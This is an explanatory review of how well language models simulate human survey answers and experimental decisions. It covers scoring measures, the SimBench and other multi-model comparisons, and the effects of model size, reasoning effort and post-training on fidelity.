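# Differences between language models in simulating human judgment, and chance findings when many models are tested

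## How a language model is scored against human judgment

To simulate human judgment, researchers use a language model's output to predict how people would answer a question or act in an experiment. Political scientists, psychologists, economists and market researchers have tried this because human studies are slow and expensive, while a model answers in seconds. Researchers call a set of model-generated answers used in place of human answers a silicon sample. Its quality depends heavily on which model produced it. Some models come close to people, others do worse than a blind guess, and nobody has a tested theory for predicting which will do well. So researchers try many models and keep the best, but the more models they try, the more likely it is that one matches the human data by chance. Judging the size of this problem requires knowing how researchers score a model against people.

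### One question, put to people and to a model

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) used a public website to ask 70,000 people about the trolley dilemma and two variants of it. In the dilemma, a runaway boxcar is about to hit five people on the main track, and a man in blue can flip a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will hit one person instead. Averaged over countries, 81% said he should flip the switch. Only 51% endorsed the sacrifice in the Footbridge variant, where saving the five means pushing a large man into the trolley's path.

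Figures like these are a human benchmark, the human answers against which a researcher scores a model. They describe only the people who answered. Visitors to the website chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. A model that outputs 81% has matched those visitors, who may not be the people the researcher cares about.

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, illustrate this for GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. "Home" is a likely word after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but after "Can you eat" the order reverses. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, on an enormous body of text, and it only continues documents. Most models in everyday use have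 also had post-training, which turns a base model into a helpful assistant, called an aligned model. Developers train it on examples of instructions with good replies (instruction tuning), reward it for replies that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or adjust it directly on pairs of better and worse replies (direct preference optimization, or DPO). The difference matters for simulation because base training rewards imitation of whatever people write, in all its variety, while post-training rewards the reply that raters like best. That reply need not be the one most people would give to a survey question, let alone reflect how they would divide over it.

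### Two ways to get percentages out of a model

A single answer from the model is nearly useless here because it shows only which option ranked first. If the output is "flip the switch", the researcher can't tell whether the split between the options is 55/45 or 95/5.

One way to get a model's prediction of how respondents will split is to read the probabilities it assigns to the answer tokens. The prompt describes the respondents, gives the question with lettered options, and ends where the answer letter should come. If the model assigns 0.9 to "A" and 0.1 to "B", the predicted split is 90/10. Sampling many one-letter answers from the same prompt estimates the same split more slowly, because each answer is a draw from those probabilities.

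The alternative is to ask the model for the percentages directly. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that pools 20 human datasets, uses the instruction "Estimate what percentage of your group would choose each option", and the model writes, say, 80 and 20.

With token probabilities, the model answers the question itself, and its uncertainty is assumed to match the spread of opinion in a population. With stated percentages, the model estimates that spread directly. The two methods can give different results, as Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. Their prompt gave the model the exact probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the odds in the prompt. The results were much closer when the model wrote out the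 odds or produced a sequence of 30 flips.

### Distance and score

Fidelity is how closely a model's output matches the human benchmark on a stated measure. For answer shares, the usual measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and predicted shares for each option.

distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the human shares, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the predicted shares. The result is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It is the fraction of respondents who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to agree.

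A distance of 0.2 may be good for one question and poor for another, so Hu and colleagues compare it with the distance of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share.

score = 100 × (1 − distance of the model ÷ distance of the uniform guess)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than the uniform guess scores 0. Suppose people split 70/30 on the switch.

| Predicted split | Distance | Score |
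|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0 | 100 |
| 80/20 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 50/50 (uniform guess) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0.3 | −50 |

The model in the 90/10 row identifies the majority correctly but still scores zero, because its overconfident prediction misses the human split by exactly as much as a prediction made with no information would. Someone who only wants to know which option most people choose needs a different measure.

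The formula can also give reasonable predictions very low scores when people are almost evenly divided. On Footbridge, where people split 51/49, the uniform guess is off by only 0.01, so a prediction of 60/40 would score −800. Hu and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the average distance of the uniform guess over all questions in a dataset. However, a model's score on one question then depends on which other questions are in the dataset.

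A model's score can depend heavily on whether its answers are taken from token probabilities or from percentages it states. Meister and colleagues measured the distance from the human shares, averaged over three sets of questions about politics, values and books. It was 0.363 for a uniform guess, 0.229 for GPT-4's stated percentages and 0.550 for its token probabilities. On the score above, the stated percentages get about 37 and the token probabilities about −50. The token probabilities score badly because they concentrate on one or two options where people's answers are spread out, and *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated percentages for that reason. Hu and colleagues use token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for instruction-tuned models. This gives each kind of model its better method, but it makes any comparison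 between the two kinds partly a comparison of methods.

### Noise in the human data

The human benchmark comes from a sample, and another sample would have given different numbers. If the true split in a population is 70/30 and a survey reaches 100 people, the observed share will miss the true one by nearly 4 percentage points on average, purely because of who happened to answer. A model that predicted the true shares exactly would therefore show a distance of about 0.04, and the researcher would attribute the survey's sampling error to the model.

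The noise from having a limited number of human responses varies widely between datasets. The European Social Survey questions in SimBench average 41,540 responses each, so their noise is negligible. Choices13k, a collection of choices between gambles, averages 17 responses per question, so a flawless prediction of a 70/30 split would typically miss the observed shares by about 0.09. Questions with more options are noisier. Meister and colleagues drew 30 answers at random from the true human shares and found that the draws differed from those shares by 0.115 on average, half the smallest distance GPT-4 achieved.

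The human split-half reference shows how much two groups of real respondents differ by chance. The researcher divides the human sample into two random halves, treats one as a model's prediction of the other, and computes the usual measure. With 100 respondents and answers divided 70/30, the halves will differ by about 0.07 on average. A model with a distance of 0.07 from one of those halves has therefore done as well as 50 real respondents would have, and a difference on that one question is not enough to rank it below a model at 0.05. A model at 0.2 has a real error. A model can also beat the reference, because both halves carry sampling noise, whereas a model that had the true shares would miss either half by only about 0.05.

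### Shares are one target among several

The scores described so far measure how closely a model matches the share of people in a group who give each answer. A researcher may have a different target for the model, and doing well on one target is only weak evidence that it will do well on another.

A model can match the overall shares of human answers without predicting individuals well. Suppose 70 of 100 respondents flip the switch. A model that assigns 70 flips at random matches the human shares exactly but gets only about 58 people right. A model that outputs "flip" for everyone gets 70 people right, but its distance from the human shares is 0.3. Neither model can rank the respondents by how willing they are to sacrifice one life for five, which a psychologist studying individual differences would need. For that purpose, researchers build "digital twins", which are prompts containing one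 person's earlier answers or interview transcript.

A digital twin, which simulates a specific person, is scored against how consistently that person answers the same questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that interviewed 1,000 people and had them answer the same survey twice, two weeks apart. The simulations were 85% as accurate at predicting people's answers as the people were at repeating them. A similar project on behavioral economics experiments reached 88%. These percentages are relative to people's consistency, so if people repeat 80% of their answers, a score of 85% means that the simulations predict 68% of answers correctly. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they simulated.

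A third target is the correlation between two scales, such as whether religious respondents are more likely to refuse to push the man. A silicon sample can match the average on both scales and still get the correlation wrong. Often the correlation is too strong. In the Pew Research Center study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

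With experiments, a model can also be scored on the size of an effect. Researchers show a message to one random group and not to another, then compare the groups' answers. To simulate this, they run the model under both conditions and take the difference. A constant bias cancels out, so a model that overstates support by ten percentage points in both groups still gets the effect exactly right. The reverse also happens, when a model's estimates of support look accurate but it greatly overstates the message's effect.

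Studies with many effects or scenarios usually report the correlation (r) between the predicted and human values. Correlation doesn't change when the same amount is added to every prediction or every prediction is multiplied by the same positive number, so a model that predicted every effect at double its true size would still score 1.

### The early results, and why one model was not enough

Optimism about simulating human judgment started with Argyle and colleagues, who coined the term "silicon sample". They gave GPT-3 thousands of first-person backstories taken from real participants in American surveys and had it answer as each participant. The relationships between demographics, attitudes and votes resembled those in the human data, a property they named algorithmic fidelity. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's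 moral ratings with average human ratings on 464 scenarios and found a correlation of 0.95. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4's predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

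All three results were real but narrower than they sounded. Dillion and colleagues called theirs "just one anecdote" and warned that a model acts as a single participant, close to the average judgment but poor at capturing the variation around it. A model's ratings can also correlate strongly with human ratings and still be too high or too low. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a follow-up with 940 people and 60 situations, in which the correlation was again high but the ratings of two OpenAI models differed clearly from the human ones in 52 situations. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the published version of the GPT-4 work, covers 469 effects and confirms the strong correlation, but here too the sizes were off. The model systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor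 of about two according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology.

Another early study found weaker agreement with human results. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to replicate 14 psychology studies with text-davinci-003, the same version of GPT-3.5 that produced the correlation of 0.95. In the eight studies they could analyze, only 37.5% of the results replicated. They could not analyze the other six because the model gave nearly the same answer on every run.

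Conflicts like this are hard to resolve when each study tests a single model from a single company. A good result might reflect language models in general, OpenAI's training, or the particular configuration, meaning the choice of model, version, prompt, sampling settings and information about the respondent. Small changes in a configuration can decide the outcome. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a simulation of the European Social Survey in which adding a country label to the prompt raised the median correlation with real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, and *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examines one of the original GPT-3 studies in light of such choices. Even the direction of a bias can change between studies. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found synthetic surveys especially error-prone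 for Republicans and Black adults, whereas Bickley notes that the GPT-4 experiments were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

Companies change and retire their models, so a validation of GPT-3 doesn't help someone choose among the dozens available today. Researchers therefore turned to multi-model batteries, which compare many models or configurations on the same human benchmark. Meister and colleagues ranked five models this way in 2024, and SimBench ranked 45 a year later.

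## What size, architecture and reasoning effort explain

Language models with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) usually simulate human judgment better, though there are many exceptions. Letting models write out more reasoning before they answer made almost no difference on the largest benchmark. The evidence on internal design is too weak to support a conclusion.

### The SimBench ranking

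The best evidence on size comes from SimBench. To build it, Hu and colleagues searched research archives for human studies with many participants, self-contained multiple-choice questions and a licence that allowed reuse. The 20 datasets they kept cover participants from more than 130 countries and include opinion surveys from Africa and Latin America, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, personality questionnaires, general-knowledge quizzes and ratings of jokes.

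SimBench has two splits. The first has 7,167 questions, with at most 500 from any dataset, and the model predicts the answers of all participants, such as a pool of American crowdworkers. The second has 6,343 cases from five large surveys, and the model predicts the answers of one group, such as people aged 30 to 49. Hu and colleagues chose questions for the second split on which groups differ strongly, so a model can't do well there by ignoring the group. The overall score is the average of the scores on the two splits.

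Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80. Its average distance from the human shares was 0.19, against 0.35 for a uniform guess. GPT-4.1 (34.55) and DeepSeek-R1 (34.52) followed, with scores too close to separate. Of the 45 entries, which count a few models twice at different reasoning settings, 34 scored below 20. Ten entries, all from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, scored below zero, which is worse than a uniform guess.

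### How much size buys

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, so Hu and colleagues measured the effect of size within families of open models, which range from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters (B).

| Family | SimBench score at each size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 8B: −0.2; 70B: 16.6; 405B: 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 3B: −12.0; 7B: 6.4; 14B: 20.8; 32B: 23.8; 72B: 27.6 |
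| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | 4B: −1.9; 12B: 18.6; 27B: 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.5B: −3.0; 3B: 8.8; 7B: 8.8; 14B: 11.9; 72B: 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 8B: 4.1; 70B: 1.2 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of size adds about the same number of points. For the instruction-tuned Llama models, the gain is about five points per doubling, so returns diminish steeply as parameters are added. At that rate, a model would have to be more than 10,000 times as large as the biggest Llama to score 100.

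The trend is also uneven. Instruction-tuned Qwen gains 14 points between 7B and 14B, then only 7 over the next fivefold increase in size. Gemma gains nothing between 12B and 27B. The base models improve much more slowly with size, and the base Llama scores lower at 70B than at 8B. Only the instruction-tuned models write out percentages, so part of the steep gains among the small ones may come from learning to produce sensible percentages at all.

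Size leaves a lot unexplained even among instruction-tuned models. Qwen2.5 72B beats Llama 3.1 70B by 11 points at nearly the same size, and Qwen2.5 14B beats that Llama model with a fifth of the parameters. Whatever the two companies did differently in training matters as much as a severalfold difference in size.

### Newer and larger models on other tests

The SimBench ranking ends with models from the first half of 2025. Later models appear in smaller studies that each use different questions and scoring, so their results can't be added to the table above. These studies still allow comparisons within a model family, where the larger or newer model often does no better than the others.

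*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 models on a scale from 0 to 100, using 30 tests based on 15 human studies of online security and privacy. Average scores ranged from 50.4 for GPT-4.1 to 63.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-4.1-Mini scored ten points higher than GPT-4.1, and Flash-Lite scored five points higher than the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. The GPT-5 models averaged 59.9, only slightly higher than the GPT-4.1 models at 57.0.

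These rankings deserve less weight than the headline suggests. Scores on single tests had a standard deviation of 27 points, so an average over 30 tests is uncertain by about 5 points, and Li and colleagues ran no significance tests. The scoring rule is also odd for 11 of the tests, which compare how often simulated participants do something under two conditions. The score rises with the ratio between the two rates, regardless of the ratio in people. If people disclose a secret 1.4 times as often on a casual website as on a formal one, a model that reproduces that ratio exactly scores 54, while a model that inflates it to 10 scores 75.

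*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports results for six models on eight public issues, with 640 simulated respondents. The six include GPT-6 Sol, the newest model in any of these comparisons, and the much older GPT-4.1-mini. Their results differed from the human shares by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. The simulated respondents also got the direction of differences between demographic groups wrong more often than right.

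Predicting individuals is harder. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models predict each real respondent's answers to the US General Social Survey or the World Values Survey from that person's demographic details. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. For comparison, Chen and colleagues built predictors without a language model. The simplest was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics.

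On the American questions, the lookup table got 58.9% of answers right and a logistic regression got 62.2%. The best language model, Sonnet 4.6, tied with the table. On the World Values Survey, the table got 38.8% right and the best language model got 27.7%. The table had a large advantage because Chen and colleagues filled it with thousands of real answers to the same questions used in the test. Their result is a strong reason not to simulate individuals where such data exist, but it is less relevant to new questions, for which nobody can build such a table.

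More capable models were not always more accurate. Llama 70B was 7 points more accurate than Llama 8B on both surveys when the models gave single answers, but Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than the weaker Haiku 4.5 on the American questions. With single answers, the stronger model in each family also stereotyped more on both surveys, exaggerating how closely people's answers follow traits such as their political views. For example, political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. A marketing team that used these models to find the most favorable group of customers would have picked the wrong group in at least half of cases. All four models were much better at predicting how the whole American sample would divide, especially when they stated percentages, which agrees with SimBench.

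The clearest case of newer models doing worse comes from a word-listing task. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (Qiu, Brisebois and Sun, 2025) used data from 106 people who each named as many words beginning with F as they could in a minute, and tested 34 models in 45 configurations. Each prompt gave one participant's age, education and number of correct words, and the model produced a list in that person's place.

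Most models produced about the right number of words, although Claude 4.6 Opus missed the number stated in the prompt by nearly four on average. But the models kept producing the same words. The people together produced 476 different words, while the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also led on SimBench, produced 226. Its successors Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced 74 and 110. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 148 and the later GPT-4.1 only 73, while Gemini 3 Pro produced half as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mixing models did not help much. When Qiu and colleagues drew each simulated participant from a randomly chosen model, they got 179 different words on average, because any two models shared about three quarters of the smaller one's vocabulary.

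Naming words for one letter in one language is a narrow test and doesn't involve judgment, but a similar rigidity appears in questionnaires. People asked the same personality question twice give the same answer about 73% of the time, according to *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026). Seven of the nine models in that study were more consistent than people. Gemma gave the same answer 99% of the time, but Qwen did so only 54% of the time.

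### When a model becomes more accurate than people

Psycholinguists had a similar problem several years earlier, when they used language models to predict how long people look at each word of a text. People slow down at words they don't expect. The usual measure of unexpectedness is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word in context. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits.

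Early studies found that better language models predicted reading times better. But Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that the fit worsened as models got larger, across five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models and on two separate datasets. The larger models underestimated how long people take to read names. Oh and Schuler attribute this to large models memorizing sequences from their training text, which lets them easily predict names that make human readers pause.

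The amount of training text seems to matter more than size. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied the two separately and found that most models predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what current models train on. The effect persisted when researchers filtered the test passages out of the training data, according to work cited in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), so contamination is not the cause. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the finding to brain scans. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) found that the best predictors resemble simple statistics over the last few words.

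Reading speed is very different from moral or political judgment, but a similar pattern appears in reasoning about everyday events. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Many people overlook where the soup is and answer "warmer". People got 71% of the problems right. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2 got 87%, but both matched the pattern of human answers less well than weaker models did. The model that matched it best, gemma-4-12b, got 61% right.

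One conjecture would reconcile these results with SimBench by explaining why the same increase in capability helps on one benchmark and hurts on another. On opinion questions, a model's errors come mostly from not knowing what people think, and larger models know more. On questions that many people get wrong, a model's answers become more like people's answers only until it matches their accuracy, and further improvement makes them less similar. Li and colleagues suggest something similar for security decisions, which people tend to make by rule of thumb.

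### Dense, mixture-of-experts and recurrent designs

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which relate each new token directly to the earlier ones. A dense transformer uses every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, so it can hold far more parameters than it uses for any one token. There is no obvious reason for either design to be better at imitating people.

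Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared dense and mixture-of-experts models on sentences containing "if". Suppose Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50," and Paul doesn't mow it. Most people conclude that he didn't get the money, although this doesn't strictly follow. If she says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven," and John isn't hungry, many people conclude that the pizza is there anyway. Morosi and colleagues gave such problems to 313 people and 25 models in four languages. The dense models gave the expected answer 63.6% of the time and the mixture-of-experts models 66.4%, a difference well within what chance could produce (p = 0.70).

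This is very weak evidence about architecture, because many of the labels are guesses. Eleven of the 25 models are closed, and Morosi and colleagues class nine of those as dense, including GPT-5 and three Claude models, although they note that companies restrict access to the architecture of such systems. These nine make up more than half of the 17 models in the dense group. The groups also differ in size and age. The dense group includes small, old models such as DistilBERT, which got none of the critical problems right, while the other group consists mostly of large, recent models.

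The score is also a poor measure of fidelity. People gave the expected answer to problems like the pizza one only 57% of the time, so a model that always gave it would score above people while matching them badly. The study does show large differences between individual models, whose accuracy on the critical problems ranged from 0 to 83%. Both groups contained good and bad performers.

*Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compared transformers with two modern recurrent models of similar size, RWKV and Mamba. Recurrent models read text in order and carry forward a compressed summary of what came before. They predicted measures of human language comprehension as well as the transformers did, and sometimes better. The advantage was not consistent, though one might have expected it to be, since human memory is also limited.

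Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test for simulating human judgment. It would compare a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model that had the same training data and post-training, and score both against the same people's responses. Recurrent models also lack a controlled comparison on surveys, moral dilemmas or economic games.

### More reasoning before the answer

Reasoning effort is easier to study, because a researcher can keep the model and change one setting. The table lists such comparisons from Hu, Li and Qiu and their colleagues. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the change was an instruction to think step by step before answering.

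| Measure | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBench score | o4-mini (low, high effort) | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| SimBench score | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (off, 4,000-token budget) | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| SimBench score | GPT-4.1 (direct, step by step) | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| SimBench score | DeepSeek-V3 (direct, step by step) | 32.89 | 33.16 |
| Security and privacy score | GPT-5 (minimal, medium effort) | 60.02 | 59.07 |
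| Different F words (people: 476) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (off, on) | 226 | 137 |
| Different F words (people: 476) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet (off, on) | 110 | 77 |
| Different F words (people: 476) | GPT-5.2 (low, high effort) | 139 | 158 |

On SimBench, extra reasoning changes no model's score by more than 1.5 points. The drop for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is statistically significant but far smaller than its lead over the next model. For anyone predicting answer shares with these models, extra reasoning mostly adds cost. It has a larger effect in the word game, where it makes Claude more repetitive and GPT-5.2 less so.

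Comparisons between different models are much harder to interpret. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, had 12 open models predict how far 341 people agreed with political statements on a five-point scale. All six reasoning models were Qwen3 or gpt-oss, and the other six were Gemma or Llama, so any difference could come from the developer instead of the reasoning. Which group did better also depends on the measure. The non-reasoning models were closer to people in scale points, with an average distance of 0.50 compared with 0.85 for the reasoning models. The reasoning models were closer on KL divergence, which heavily penalizes a model for almost never giving an answer that people do give, but only because of one bad result from the smallest Gemma. Larger models were not consistently better here either, as gpt-oss did slightly worse in scale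 points at 120B than at 20B. The best of the 12 models was still 0.28 points away from the human answers, while two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.06.

Hu and colleagues suspect that extra reasoning fails to help because it makes the model deliberate more rationally than people do. People often answer from habit or a quick impression, and careful step-by-step reasoning leads to different answers. Two papers lend this some support. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that, across model families and sizes, models that reason first make more rational choices than models that don't. Unless instructed otherwise, they default to the option with the highest expected gain. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which tested models in experiments on stock ordering and forecasting, the models were on average closer to the optimal decision than people were.

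In one forecasting task, the right response to a fluctuation in a stable market is to ignore it. People moved their forecasts 59% of the way toward it, and every model moved less, which put the models closer to the optimum. In an unstable market, the right response is to move 94% of the way. People moved 89%, and the models again moved less, which put them further from the optimum than people. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reviews studies of strategic games in which strong reasoning ability did not reliably produce rational play. *Sparks of Rationality* also found that the reasoning models were better at reproducing the direction in which emotions shift people's choices, so deliberation can make a model more like people in one respect and less like them in another.

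The explanation fits SimBench itself less well than it first appears to. The aligned models there state percentages for a whole group, so a model that reasons well could conclude that most people will choose badly and answer accordingly. Rational deliberation would lower the score only if the model confused what is sensible with what people do. One could test this directly by switching reasoning on and off in one model and checking whether reasoning moves its percentages toward the rational option on questions where people often don't choose it.

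## How post-training changes what a model predicts

The top scorers on SimBench are all aligned models, yet in a large study of repeated games, base models predicted people better in nine comparisons out of ten. Post-training moves a model's answers toward ones raters approve of. This improves predictions when most people would give the approved answer, and worsens them when people are divided or do things nobody would recommend. How a researcher extracts the prediction matters just as much. Post-training makes a model's token probabilities a worse forecast of how people's answers are split, but usually makes the percentages it states more accurate.

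### What a reward does to a 70/30 split

In RLHF, each reply gets a numerical reward, usually from a second model trained to predict which replies human raters prefer. Training on this reward alone would push the model toward the single highest-scoring reply, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the probabilities the model started with. The penalty is the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different.

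Take a question with a few possible answers. Let bᵢ be the starting probability of answer i (here, the base model's), pᵢ its new probability and rᵢ its reward. Training looks for the new probabilities that maximize

Σ pᵢ rᵢ − β × Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ ÷ bᵢ)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so rᵢ − β log(pᵢ ÷ bᵢ) must be the same for every answer. Solving for pᵢ gives

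pᵢ = bᵢ × exp(rᵢ ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that rises with its reward. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use this formula to explain why post-training can make a model worse at predicting people.

With two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp((r₁ − r₂) ÷ β). A reward gap of about 1.1β makes this factor 3. If the base model splits 70/30 between the answers, its odds are 7 to 3, and training changes them to 21 to 3, a split of 87.5/12.5.

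| How people split | Distance of the base model (70/30) | Distance after the tilt (87.5/12.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0 | 0.175 |
| 79/21 | 0.09 | 0.085 |
| 95/5 | 0.25 | 0.075 |

The same training makes a perfect prediction inaccurate in the top row and improves a poor one in the bottom row. When people split about 79/21, the prediction is equally far off before and after training. If raters prefer the answer that only 30% of people give, training tilts the prediction the other way, to 44/56, and the model gets the majority wrong.

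The formula describes reward training that has fully succeeded. It also applies to DPO, which aims at the same tilted probabilities without a separate reward model, but not to instruction tuning, which uses example replies and no reward. The formula doesn't give the size of the tilt on a survey question. Raters mostly judge replies to ordinary requests, so the tilt on a question about, say, trust in banks depends on how the model generalizes from their preferences. If the two answers earned the same reward, the trained model would keep the base model's split between them.

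Hu and colleagues point to another reason for narrowing. Base training heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something people write, so the model has to cover the whole range. Reward training has the opposite asymmetry: it penalizes a model only slightly for settling on one well-rewarded reply and dropping other good ones. This asymmetry matters only to the extent that real training falls short of the optimum, because at the exact optimum the probabilities are the tilted ones whichever way the error is measured.

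### Where people agree and where they divide

SimBench can be used to test this account because it includes 13 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement among people with normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly. On a question with two options, a 95/5 split has an entropy of 0.29, and a 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.88. They grouped the questions by entropy and computed the average change in score from the base model to the tuned model for each group.

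Tuning gives a gain of up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agree. The gain shrinks steadily as disagreement rises, reaches zero at an entropy of about 0.8 (a split of roughly 76/24) and becomes a loss above that. The correlation between entropy and gain is −0.942, which is so strong partly because it compares averages of many questions. In a regression on single questions, the dataset, the model and the entropy together explain only 17% of the variation in distance, so entropy predicts poorly how tuning will affect any one question.

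Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A flat prediction does well when people are almost evenly divided, and a uniform guess is perfect when the split is exactly even. Tuned models make less flat predictions, with entropy 0.11 lower on average. Any two models that differed in this way would show a similar slope, whatever caused the difference, so the graph is consistent with the reward account but also with other explanations.

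Hu and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate the harm tuning does from its benefits. The analysis splits tuning's effect on the score into a part that passes through the entropy of the model's predictions and a part that doesn't. With one regression, they estimated that tuning lowers entropy by 0.11. With a second, they estimated that the score rises by 15.6 points per unit of entropy when everything else is equal. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives a loss of 1.74 points through lower entropy. The second regression also gives a direct gain of 6.46 points from tuning at equal entropy, so the net effect is a gain of 4.72 points.

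Hu and colleagues attribute the direct gain mainly to better instruction following, but it also includes the effect of letting only the tuned models state percentages. When they read the tuned models' token probabilities instead, every model they checked scored much worse, and many scored far below zero. The net benefit of tuning on SimBench therefore depends on letting tuned models state percentages.

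### Base models ahead in repeated games

Shapira and colleagues read token probabilities from both kinds of model. They compared 120 pairs from 23 model families on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games, then on single-round games and choices between lotteries. In each pair, they counted the model whose predictions correlated more strongly with people's decisions as the better one.

| Task | What the person decides | Human decisions | Base wins | Aligned wins |
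|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum that may lose value each round | Accept or reject an offer | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, 20 rounds | Whether to buy from a seller who may lie about quality | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation over a price | Accept, reject or deal with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, 10 rounds | Which of two moves to make | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
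| Single-round games with two moves each | Which of two moves to make | about 93,000 | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | Which of two gambles to take | about 30,000 | 28 | 62 |

For each decision in the repeated games, the prompt contains the rules and the history so far, and ends with a half-written answer. The probability the model assigns to an answer such as "accept" is its prediction. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair of models from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid answers, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. This left 235 of 480 possible comparisons, and base models won 213 of them (91%). Without the filters, base models still won 380 of the 480 (79%).

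The base models predict single decisions in the repeated games better than their post-trained versions do, but still not well, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.5. The gap between the two versions can be large. For Gemma 3 27B, post-training reduced the correlation from 0.42 to 0.08 in bargaining and from 0.38 to 0.04 in negotiation, but raised it from 0.46 to 0.69 on lotteries. In bargaining, the median gap grew with model size, from 0.22 among models below 3 billion parameters to 0.36 among those with 14 billion or more.

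Base models stayed ahead when both kinds of model received the same prompt format, by 5 to 1 with plain text and by 5.3 to 1 with the chat format. Their lead therefore didn't come only from the original setup, which gave base models plain text and aligned models their usual chat format. Shapira and colleagues also varied the wording in bargaining and negotiation. Even when the instructions asked the model to predict what a participant had decided, base models won 105 comparisons and lost 3, so the aligned models' errors can't come only from misunderstanding whose decision they should give. The study did not ask any model to state a percentage, so its result concerns only token probabilities.

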